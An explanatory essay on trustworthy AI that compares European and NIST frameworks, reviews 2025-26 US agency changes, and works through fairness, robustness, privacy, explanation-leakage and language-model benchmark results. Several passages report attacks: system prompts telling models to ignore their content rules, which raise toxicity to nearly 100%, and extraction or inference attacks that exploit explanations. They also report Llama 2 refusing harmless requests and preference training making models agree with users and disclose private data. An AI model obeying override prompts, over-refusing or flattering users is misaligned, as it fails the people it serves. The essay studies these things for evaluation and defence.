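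The largest difference in content is human oversight. "Human agency and oversight" is the first of the seven European requirements, but NIST has no such characteristic. NIST mentions human intervention under "valid and reliable", for cases where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors, and under "safe", where it recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour. The Core covers oversight as part of a procedure, which includes defining and documenting how people will oversee a system. ANSI (2026) also lists systems that alert human supervisors when conditions deteriorate among its examples for the planned infrastructure profile.

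Under NIST's characteristics, people step in because something has gone wrong. The European group also wanted oversight to protect the freedom of the people affected, which matters even when a system works perfectly. If the retailer's tool were accurate, unbiased and entirely automatic, the European list would still give the company a reason to let a person review rejections, while NIST's characteristics would give it much less reason to do so. NIST also has no counterpart to the European requirement on societal and environmental well-being, although its definition of safety mentions the environment.

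### The revision ordered in 2025

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST put a notice on its website that a revision was in progress. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work in slides for its outside advisory committee. No revised text appears to have come out by early December 2026, and the 2023 version remains in use.

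The order affects less of the text on the seven characteristics than the controversy around such terms would suggest. The chapter that defines them does not mention misinformation or climate change. It refers once to "equality and equity", in the passage on fairness, and once to the diversity of input from interested parties. The clearest target is a category under the Core's govern function that covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. The 2024 generative AI profile covers false information, but the plan names only the framework.

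NIST could therefore comply by deleting a few phrases and one category while keeping "fair, with harmful bias managed" as it stands. This seems the most likely outcome, because statistical bias is also an accuracy problem, regardless of one's views on equity, and American employers remain subject to discrimination law with or without the framework. NIST has also kept bias on its agenda in 2026 as the topic of a working group in its AI consortium.

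NIST could also make a deeper revision. Under a broad reading of the order, it would be hard to keep the text on systemic bias, which refers to social norms and existing disparities. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration uses "bias" mainly to mean political slant in language models, and a revised characteristic could move toward that meaning. The retailer would still have reason to compare the scores of men and women, but it would no longer be prompted at the mapping stage to ask whether decades of hiring practice had shaped the data.

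### What changed in the work and what changed only in name

The framework belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and most of the renaming has happened in other parts of the agency. The AI Safety Institute, created under the Biden administration, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026 the AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organizations that advise on measurement, also dropped "safety" from its name. The order of 29 September 2026 then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

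The 2025 change affected the center's goals. The March 2026 slides list five focus areas for CAISI, none of which is safety: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The center also now evaluates Chinese models, including whether they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. These evaluations follow directly from the Action Plan.

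Much of the testing continued after the AI Safety Institute became CAISI. CAISI's slides include work on hijacking AI agents that the center published in January 2025, before the name change. They also describe tests of dangerous capabilities in cyber, chemical and biological fields, and agreements that give the center access to leading companies' models before release. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the center evaluates advanced models "for safety and capabilities", although its name no longer includes the word "safety".

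Control of the center has been less stable than its work. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the center's director resigned in July 2026 after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. If that happens, people close to the president will have more say over what the center tests, which could matter more than what the center is called.

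The consortium is harder to judge. It started in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280, but NIST has not published records of its meetings or results, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Without those records, outsiders cannot compare the old work with the new. NIST announced a changed scope and six task groups, and asked existing members to sign an amendment. Three of the groups will deal with subjects that would also have fitted the old name: risks and impacts, bias and the limitations of generative tools, and chemical and biological security.

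The September order, by contrast, changed almost nothing except terminology. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by a Washington law firm, explains that the new term covers the same technology as the existing legal definition of AI, and that statutes and earlier documents stay as they are. The order requires the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The scope could therefore still change if Congress agrees.

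The change to NIST's website has been shallow so far. By the day after the order, its main page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, but the menu below still listed the AI Risk Management Framework. On a program page updated the same day, under the heading "Using AI to Enhance Productivity", NIST (2026) promises to use SI for that purpose. In November the agency published a report on managing "SI incidents", based on a workshop held in May, months before the order. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

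Some recent documents do have new content, but not because of the name. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on machine learning and concentrates on AI agents, which give attackers more to exploit because they act on a user's behalf. Another November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure what AI adds to people's abilities.

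The new term can mislead anyone comparing trustworthy AI with AI safety. Safety researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, but the federal bank regulator's guidance for its examiners (OCC, 2026) now uses "super intelligence" for software that makes credit decisions, processes payments and detects fraud. Finding the phrase in an American document therefore doesn't show whether its writers were worried about losing control of AI.

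## How the properties are measured and where they conflict

The European group and NIST both leave the choice of metrics to the user. Researchers have proposed exact measures for fairness, robustness, privacy and, less convincingly, explainability. Developers can use these measures to work out what one system can achieve at the same time. Some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible. In other cases, improving one property often worsens another, and how much varies a lot with the method and the data. The evidence in this section comes from models that score or classify things, such as loan applications and photographs.

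### Three definitions of fairness, one loan model

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the bank for a loan. In group A, 500 would repay, and in group B, 200 would. The model approves 500 people in A, of whom 400 repay, and 200 in B, of whom 160 repay.

Three common definitions of fairness compare the groups in different ways. The vertical bar means "given that".

- *Demographic parity*: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)
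- *Equalized odds*: P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B), and P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)
- *Predictive parity*: P(repays | approved, A) = P(repays | approved, B)

| Definition | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Equalized odds | True-positive rate (TPR): approvals among people who would repay | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
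| Equalized odds | False-positive rate (FPR): approvals among people who would default | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Predictive parity | Precision (PPV): repayment among approved people | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |

The bank can defend this model on the grounds that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups, and approved loans are equally likely to be repaid. A critic can answer that the bank approves people in A two and a half times as often as people in the other group, and that applicants who will default are four times as likely to get a loan if they belong to A.

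A real bank would have only part of this table, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can measure approval rates and precision from its own records, but it has to estimate both of the rates in equalized odds. One way to estimate them is to approve a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, which costs money. Banks therefore have a practical reason to prefer predictive parity.

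### Why the bank cannot equalize everything

Let p be the share of a group who would repay. Out of all the applicants in that group, the bank approves a share p × TPR who repay and a share (1 − p) × FPR who default. Among approved people, the ratio of defaulters to repayers must also equal (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of precision. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the false-positive rate gives

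FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If precision and the true-positive rate are the same in both groups, the false-positive rates can only match if p does too, or if no approved applicant defaults. The formula comes from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) and holds for any way of making yes-or-no decisions, including a human loan officer's judgment.

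The bank could try several repairs:

- It could approve 500 people in each group. But only 200 people in B would repay, so at least 300 loans there would fail, compared with 40 now, and precision in B could not exceed 40%. Defaults also hurt the borrowers.
- It could raise the false-positive rate in B to 20% by approving another 120 people who will default. This achieves equalized odds, but precision in B falls to 50%.
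- It could build a better model for A that approves only 25 future defaulters instead of 100. This is a real improvement and also achieves equalized odds, but precision is then 94% in A and 80% in B.
- It could keep precision at 80% and bring the false-positive rate in A down to 5% by approving far fewer people. It would then approve only 100 of the 500 people in A who would repay, so the true-positive rates would be 20% and 80%.

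Even a perfect model would fail demographic parity, because it would approve exactly 50% of A and 20% of B.

The same dispute arose over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning equal precision for both groups. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County and showed that both claims were correct. The reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so wherever the tool satisfied predictive parity, its error rates had to differ between the groups.

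In concurrent work, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The first of its three conditions is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 70%, about 70% repay. The second is that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who would default do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same p. Even coming close on all three requires data close to one of those two cases.

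These results are proven, so no better algorithm will overturn them, but the size of the conflict depends on the difference in p. If 48% of group B would repay instead of 20%, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 18.5% in B against 20% in A, a difference few people would object to. p can also change, because repayment depends partly on the interest rate and the repayment schedule. A bank that offered group B better terms might therefore narrow the difference in p, which adjusting the model cannot do.

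### Robustness as worst-case error

An ordinary error rate is an average over the inputs that a model happens to receive. To measure robustness, researchers average over the worst version of each input. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use a formula that amounts to

E[ max L(x′, y) ], with the maximum over every x′ within distance r of x

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer and L the loss. If L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the result is the worst-case error, and subtracting it from 100% gives the robust accuracy. Suppose loan applicants can exaggerate their income by up to 2% without anyone noticing. An applicant then counts towards the worst-case error if any stated income within 2% of the true one leads to the wrong decision.

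Tsipras and colleagues note that the right choice of r and of which kinds of change to allow depends on the field. Finding the true maximum is also hard. Most researchers search for damaging changes with attack algorithms, which can miss the worst one, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high. Exact verification would avoid this error, but according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), it belongs to a class of problems whose computing time can grow extremely fast with model size.

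Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial data set to show why robustness can reduce accuracy. One strong feature matches the correct answer 95% of the time, and many weak features are each slightly informative. A model that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can reverse them all, which cuts the model's accuracy to below 1%. They proved that any model with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this data has at most 19% robust accuracy. A model that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from which features carry the information.

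The same choice could arise with a loan model. A verified repayment history is hard to fake. Many small details on a form may together predict repayment better, but applicants can easily adjust them.

The standard way to make a model robust is *adversarial training*. At each step, the developer looks for the most damaging small change to each training example and trains the model on the changed version. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) calculates how much accuracy this loses on unaltered images. It compares 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with the published accuracy of ordinary models that have the same or a similar architecture. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

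| Test and permitted change | Robust models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

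This is not a controlled experiment, because about half of the comparisons use an approximate match and the models in a pair may differ in training data and other details. The conclusion still holds with exact matches only, where the mean loss is between 4 and 14 points. Robust models beat their ordinary counterparts in only two cases, both by less than half a point.

But robust models now lose less ordinary accuracy than they used to. A robust CIFAR-10 model tested in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) classified 87% of ordinary images and 47% of attacked images correctly. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, a much larger network, classifies 94% of ordinary images correctly and 75% of images under a tougher set of attacks. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*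 (2026), other methods that reduce the conflict include adding unlabelled training data and giving extra weight to examples that the model gets wrong. When training data is scarce, adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

Training a model against stronger attacks can also lower its ordinary accuracy while barely improving its robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 model trained against stronger attacks than usual. Its robust accuracy rose from 50.72% to 50.91%, while its ordinary accuracy dropped from 82.09% to 77.57%. A different training method did better on both measures, with 51.00% robust accuracy and 82.63% ordinary accuracy.

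Adversarial training can also make a model less fair. Liu and colleagues cite research in which it widened the differences in accuracy and robustness between groups, even when the training data was balanced.

### Differential privacy and the fairness audit

The usual formal standard for privacy is *differential privacy*, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as publishing a count with noise added. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

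P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, including a customer's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105, so the result reveals very little about whether the customer is in the data. At ε = 1, the maximum factor is 2.7. δ allows for a small probability that this guarantee fails, and developers usually set it far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

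The standard method for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 at ε = 0.1, regardless of the group's size.

An outside auditor who is allowed to see only noisy counts would therefore struggle to check the bank's true-positive rates. In group B, 200 people would repay and the model approves 160 of them, a true-positive rate of 80%. Noise of 14 people is 7% of 200, so the auditor could easily measure 73% or 87% instead. The auditor could not reliably detect a five-point gap between the groups.

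Suppose the auditor wants to check a smaller group, such as disabled applicants, in which 20 people would repay and the model approves 16. The noise is now 71% of the group's size. The auditor would get an impossible count, below zero or above 20, more than 40% of the time. Even without privacy protection, a rate based on 20 people is uncertain by about nine points, but the privacy noise is eight times as large. Discrimination against small minorities is therefore the hardest kind to detect from privacy-protected data.

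The bank could reduce the problem by raising ε to 1, which shrinks the noise to 1.4 people, or 7% of the group of 20. It could also give a trusted auditor the raw data under a confidentiality agreement and add noise only to the figures it publishes. Neither method helps if the bank never recorded who is disabled, so data minimization, the practice of collecting no more personal data than necessary, can prevent a fairness audit altogether.

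Privacy protections can affect the model itself as well as the audit. Developers can add noise during training to protect privacy. This noise obscures the signal from small groups first because the data contains less information about them, as Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) explain in a position paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that differential privacy is unlikely to be compatible with exactly equal true-positive rates, but the same work showed that a model can combine it with approximately equal rates, which would be good enough for most purposes.

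### Robust models can leak their training data

Researchers also test privacy by attacking a model. In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker has someone's record and tries to work out whether the developer used it to train the model. If the training data came from a hospital, correctly guessing that the record was used reveals that the person was a patient there.

Song and colleagues tested whether robust models are easier to attack in this way, using six robust training methods and three image datasets. The attacker received a record that was equally likely to come from the training data or from outside it, so random guessing would be right half the time. The attacker guessed "training data" if the model's confidence in the correct answer was above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 57.43% of the time against an ordinary model and 75.67% of the time against a robust one.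 The robust model also had lower accuracy on unaltered images, 87.25% compared with 95.01%.

Leakage also grew as the protection got stronger. When the researchers trained models to withstand pixel changes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the attack succeeded 67%, 72% and 76% of the time. They attribute this to robust training making a model stable around its training examples but much less so around new ones. The CIFAR-10 model withstood pixel changes on 96% of its training images but only 47% of its test images, and an attacker can exploit that difference. The researchers picked the threshold that worked best for the attacker, so the success rates are closer to a worst case than to what a typical attacker would achieve.

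*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) reports the same conflict with a different attack, which reconstructs faces from a face recognition model and assumes that the attacker has full access to it. Existing defences against reconstruction also made the models easier to fool. For each percentage point a defence cut from the rate of successful reconstructions, robust accuracy fell by between 0.31 and 5.4 points, depending on how much the attacker could change an image. When the researchers reversed adversarial training, teaching a model to rely on fragile patterns that mean nothing to a human eye, successful reconstructions dropped from 84% to 6.5%.

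However, the two studies disagree about the cause. Song and colleagues attribute it to the model's closer fit to its training data. Torp and colleagues made a model memorize its training data completely by giving the faces random labels, and the reconstruction attack failed. That model would presumably be very easy to attack by membership inference, since it gives the memorized label for nearly every training image and cannot predict the label of a new one. Calling a model private therefore means little without specifying the attack, just as calling it robust means little without specifying r.

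### Shapley values and whether they are faithful

Explainability is the hardest of the four properties to measure, because a good explanation has to be both true to the model and useful to a person. *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory, are a common way to explain a single decision. They divide the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the features on the form. For feature i out of n, the value is

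φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the remaining ones have values from other customers. φᵢ is the average change in this score from adding feature i to S, over all the orders in which the features could be added.

A hypothetical loan model uses two features, income and debt, and its average score is 50. For one applicant, the score is 60 with only income filled in, 30 with only debt, and 35 with both. Adding income raises the score by 10 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, +7.5. Adding debt lowers the score by 20 if it comes first and by 25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −22.5. The two values add up to −15, the gap between this applicant's score and the average. The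 bank can say that debt was the main reason it refused the loan.

With 30 features there are more than a billion sets to check, so software such as SHAP uses approximations or shortcuts for particular types of model. The results also depend on which other customers' data fills in the missing values.

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model actually does. In one common test, the tester deletes features and checks whether the score changes as the explanation implies. Replacing the applicant's debt with other customers' values moves the score from 35 to 60, while replacing income moves it from 35 to 30. Debt therefore has the larger effect, which matches its higher rank in the explanation. With many features, the tester deletes them in ranked order, starting with the highest, and checks that the score changes faster than when features are deleted in random order.

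The test fills in missing values in much the same way as the Shapley calculation, so the two can agree just because they share that method. Mixing one applicant's income with another's debt can also create applicants who could not exist, and the model's behaviour on them is irrelevant. Passing the test doesn't show that the model is fair, since a faithful explanation can describe a biased model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* adds that explanations can be unstable and that people can manipulate them.

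### Explanations that give data away

An explanation is useful because it reveals more than the decision alone, but an attacker can use the extra information too. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), by Shokri, Strobel and Zick, is an early study of this problem. According to *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), the study found that membership inference worked better when the attacker had explanations as well as predictions.

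Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies, up to August 2026, of attacks that use a model's explanations. Thirteen covered copying the model, nine covered membership inference and four covered reconstructing private records, with one study counted twice. In one copying experiment, researchers needed about 1,000 queries to make a 95% accurate copy of a digit classifier when it returned only its answers, and 10 when it also returned a map of how each pixel affected the answer. For a simple linear loan model, a single explanation of this kind would reveal every weight.

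In the most worrying attack for a bank, the attacker first applies for loans with invented details and learns how those details relate to the Shapley values returned as explanations. If the attacker then gets hold of another customer's explanation, they can work backwards to that customer's private details. *DeepLeak* (2026) reports that the researchers who developed this attack showed that it worked on leading commercial machine-learning services. A letter that explains a refusal is therefore sensitive even if it contains no personal figures.

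Other types of explanation also leak information about the training data. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as a debt 2,000 euros lower. *Explanations Leak* (2026) found that counterfactuals make membership inference highly effective. Some systems explain a decision by showing the most influential training examples. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a direct breach of the training data's privacy.

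Much of this evidence probably exaggerates the role of explanations. Oksuz and colleagues point out that studies should compare the same attacker with and without the explanation, whereas many also gave the attacker a better method. In one of the cleaner comparisons, explanations improved the accuracy of a copied model by 1.25 and 1.53 points on two simple image collections and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones. These gains are real but much smaller than one would expect from the hundredfold reduction in queries.

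Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. For example, limiting the number of queries slows an attacker trying to copy the model but does nothing about a stolen letter. *Explanations Leak*, however, found that training a model with privacy protection does not necessarily make its explanations worse. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that robust models have clearer explanations and that training a model to have clear explanations can make it more robust.

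### Does "balance" tell a developer what to do?

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, collected the known side effects of defending each property.

| A defence of | Can worsen |
| --- | --- |
| Security against manipulation | Accuracy, discrimination, membership inference, reconstruction of training data, leaks about the make-up of that data |
| Privacy | Accuracy, discrimination, manipulation of inputs or training data |
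| Fairness | Accuracy, manipulation of inputs or training data, membership inference, leaks about the make-up of the training data |

These entries record what studies have found in particular cases, so a developer should treat them as a list of things to check. Some side effects are helpful. In a simulation by Binkyte and colleagues, adding noise for privacy also made a model fairer by weakening its reliance on one sensitive feature.

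The usual advice for such conflicts is to find a balance. Liu and colleagues recommend making a trade-off "according to our needs", and Wing writes that trustworthy AI requires exploring trade-offs. Under the European guidelines, developers should weigh the options and document their choice, while NIST asks them to justify it.

This advice is somewhat useful because a developer who follows it has to measure several properties at once. The measurements will sometimes show that one design is worse than another on every property, and the developer can then reject it without deciding how much each property matters. For example, another method beat the CIFAR-10 model with 50.91% robust accuracy and 77.57% ordinary accuracy on both measures.

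Once the bank has discarded the bad designs, though, it still has to decide whether to accept unequal false-positive rates, unequal precision or unequal approval rates. Aiming for "balance" doesn't settle this, because every option is a balance of some kind, and each harms different people. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to settle conflicts between definitions of fairness. Chouldechova goes a little further and suggests that demographic parity suits hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

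One proposal for resolving these conflicts is to ask the public. Bosri and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States about systems for mortgages, hiring, prison sentences and health insurance. Participants chose between two properties at a time and had no neutral option. When fairness conflicted with privacy (protection against membership inference), 60% chose privacy for mortgages but 76% chose fairness for hiring. In every setting, most participants chose accuracy over fairness, including 75% for mortgages.

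I would not use that last figure to set policy. The researchers described bias in neutral terms, telling participants that the system favoured brunettes. People may be much less willing to accept a system that favours one ethnic group. The differences between settings are more informative because they suggest that no single ranking of the properties would satisfy people everywhere.

Binkyte and colleagues argue that developers can avoid some of these choices by modelling causes. They simulated a hospital that predicts which patients will return within 30 days. Age affected the prediction through laboratory results, which they considered legitimate, and through type of insurance, which they considered unfair. A general fairness constraint weakened both routes and reduced accuracy. A model that used a diagram of the causes to block only the unfair route scored best on fairness, privacy and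 explainability, but a method that used less causal knowledge predicted better for a hospital that was not in the training data.

The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is a single simulation with invented data, in which the researchers knew the true causes because they had specified them. Somebody must also still make a value judgement about which causal routes are fair, and in lending that is often the whole dispute. For example, if women repay less often because they earn less, people may disagree about whether income is a legitimate reason to refuse them. Chouldechova's formula applies to any set of decisions, so it also constrains those made with a causal model.

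To act on the advice, a developer would need to know which measure to use, what gap is acceptable, which property to sacrifice first and who decides. For the bank, a usable rule might let true-positive rates differ by at most five percentage points between groups with at least 200 repayers, and require published counts to satisfy differential privacy at ε = 1. The noise at that level is less than 1% of the smallest group covered, so an auditor could check the rule, though it would remain uncertain whether the people the bank refused would have repaid.

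General frameworks like NIST's cover too many uses to set such numbers. People in the survey wanted different things from a mortgage system than from a hiring system, which is a reason to set separate rules for each. A financial regulator could write the mortgage rules without knowing anything about hiring.

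## Whether the properties rise and fall together in language models

The measurements discussed so far came from models that score loans or sort photographs. Language models, which write text in response to a request (a *prompt*), are harder to assess because the same model may draft letters, give medical advice and write code. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that score a language model on many properties at once. The results also help settle whether "trustworthiness" is one quality or several. If models that do well on privacy also do well on fairness and robustness, a single score could summarize all three. Otherwise, that score would mislead anyone choosing a model.

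### From a prompt to a score

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two OpenAI models from March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness, machine ethics (recognizing wrong actions) and three kinds of robustness.

The stereotype test illustrates the method. The researchers wrote 1,152 statements, each linking one of 24 groups of people to one of 16 stereotypes, and asked the model whether it agreed. The bias score is the share of statements it agreed with. They then repeated the test with different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Some prompts were harmless, some told the model to ignore its content rules, and some told it both to ignore those rules and to be biased against a particular group.

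GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but less trustworthy under hostile instructions, possibly because it follows instructions more precisely. Both models produced toxic text with a probability below 32% on ordinary prompts and close to 100% on prompts designed to break their rules.

Researchers usually combine such results into a total by converting each one to a common scale, averaging the test scores within each property and then averaging the property scores.

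*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. It scored them on six properties: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It also discussed transparency and accountability but did not score them, which is reasonable because prompts cannot show whether a company answers for its mistakes.

The more capable models in TrustLLM were generally also more trustworthy. For example, models that were good at judging whether one sentence follows from another also resisted attacks better. Exceptions included Llama 2, which refused so many harmless requests that it became less useful. *TrustLDM* (2026), a benchmark for a newer type of language model, cites a study of open models in which more capable models were not necessarily more trustworthy.

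*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that a model's general ability and size often explain high scores on safety benchmarks, with little contribution from deliberate safety work. If so, the properties are linked partly because better models give better answers to test questions.

### Nineteen models compared

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) present TrustGen, the successor to TrustLLM, in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*. TrustGen generates new test cases instead of reusing a fixed list. They tested 19 language models, whose average scores were between 74.9 and 82.8 out of 100, and concluded that the gap between leading models had narrowed. The table shows five of the 19.

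| Model | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Robustness | Ethics | Advanced AI risk | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 65.5 | 96.1 | 78.9 | 93.0 | 69.5 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 93.7 | 80.3 | 99.0 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0 | 88.3 | 78.0 | 96.0 | 74.9 | 90.6 | 79.7 |
| Yi-lightning | 60.5 | 86.1 | 74.3 | 97.1 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 99.4 | 78.5 | 55.7 | 78.6 |

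The averages also include privacy, which the table leaves out because the published figures look wrong. For 16 of the 19 models, the privacy score matches the fairness score to two decimal places. This is probably a copying error. If so, most of the averages count fairness twice.

The other columns do not all rise and fall together. Across all 19 models, the correlation between safety and fairness is about 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Safety's correlation with "advanced AI risk" is only about 0.1, and its correlation with ethics is about −0.5, though this shrinks to −0.2 without OpenAI's two o1 models. Nineteen models, several from the same companies, are too few for precise conclusions, but if the columns measured a single quality, all the correlations should have been clearly positive.

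Changing one model and testing it again gives cleaner evidence. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) uses TrustLLM to test Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, before and after *pruning*, which removes some of a model's internal connections to reduce the computing power it needs. In four of the five pruned versions, ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness all fell. In the fifth, fairness rose from 44.7% to 54.5%, while ethics fell from 82.2% to 74.9%, privacy from 60.1% to 52.7% and robustness from 68.9% to 63.6%. Fairness fell as low as 24.4% in another version, so its score may be less stable than the other three.

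Scores for more recent models are harder to find. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives preliminary 2026 results for 17 models on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and avoiding socially harmful actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads with 81, and GPT-5.5 has 76. For each of the top five models, the total equals the average of three component scores, one of which is 100 for all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both scored 68 on a second component, so they differ only on the third, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74 and GPT-5.5 scored 59.

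Other new benchmarks cover a single field. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) covers mental health and adds two properties that matter there: recognizing a crisis and referring it for help, and not simply agreeing with the user.

### How preference training moved each property

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the preferred one. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested whether RLHF also makes a model more trustworthy.

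They used four small open models, three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B, and about 100,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained the resulting models further with two standard methods of learning from comparisons between answers, applied separately: PPO, which uses a second model to score answers, and DPO, which does not. They tested the models at every stage. The changes below are relative to the original models and averaged over the four models and both methods.

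| Property | What they measured | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine ethics | Wrong actions that the model failed to call wrong | Down 31% (better) |
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five attempts to continue a text | Negligible |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with biased statements | Up 150% (worse) |
| Truthfulness | Correct answers to 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% (worse) |
| Privacy | Disclosure of details that the user had called private | Up 12% (worse) |

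The models at first missed 56.8% of the wrong actions, which fell to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Agreement with biased statements rose from under 40% to over 80%.

The stage in which the models imitated the preferred answers caused most of the loss in truthfulness and most of the rise in bias, while the stage in which they learned from the comparisons caused most of the privacy leaks. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness examples made the models more inclined to agree with users and do what they ask. In the privacy test, for instance, the user gives the model several people's phone numbers, tells it to keep them private and then asks for one of them.

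The same tendency could explain part of the improvement in ethics. In that test, models had to say whether each of 983 actions was morally wrong, and all of them were, so the right answer was always yes. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would look more ethical on this test and more prejudiced on the stereotype test. Including some harmless actions would have distinguished better moral judgement from a habit of agreeing.

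Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on a current model. Li and colleagues expected larger models to follow the same trends, because earlier work had not found them to be inherently more trustworthy on the properties that got worse. But they note that commercial developers have used their own data with extra safety labels. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 went through much more elaborate training, and Wang and colleagues found them far less toxic than GPT-3, which had no preference training. The experiment therefore supports the narrow conclusion that general preference data does not produce these properties by itself, but it is weak evidence about the models people use today.

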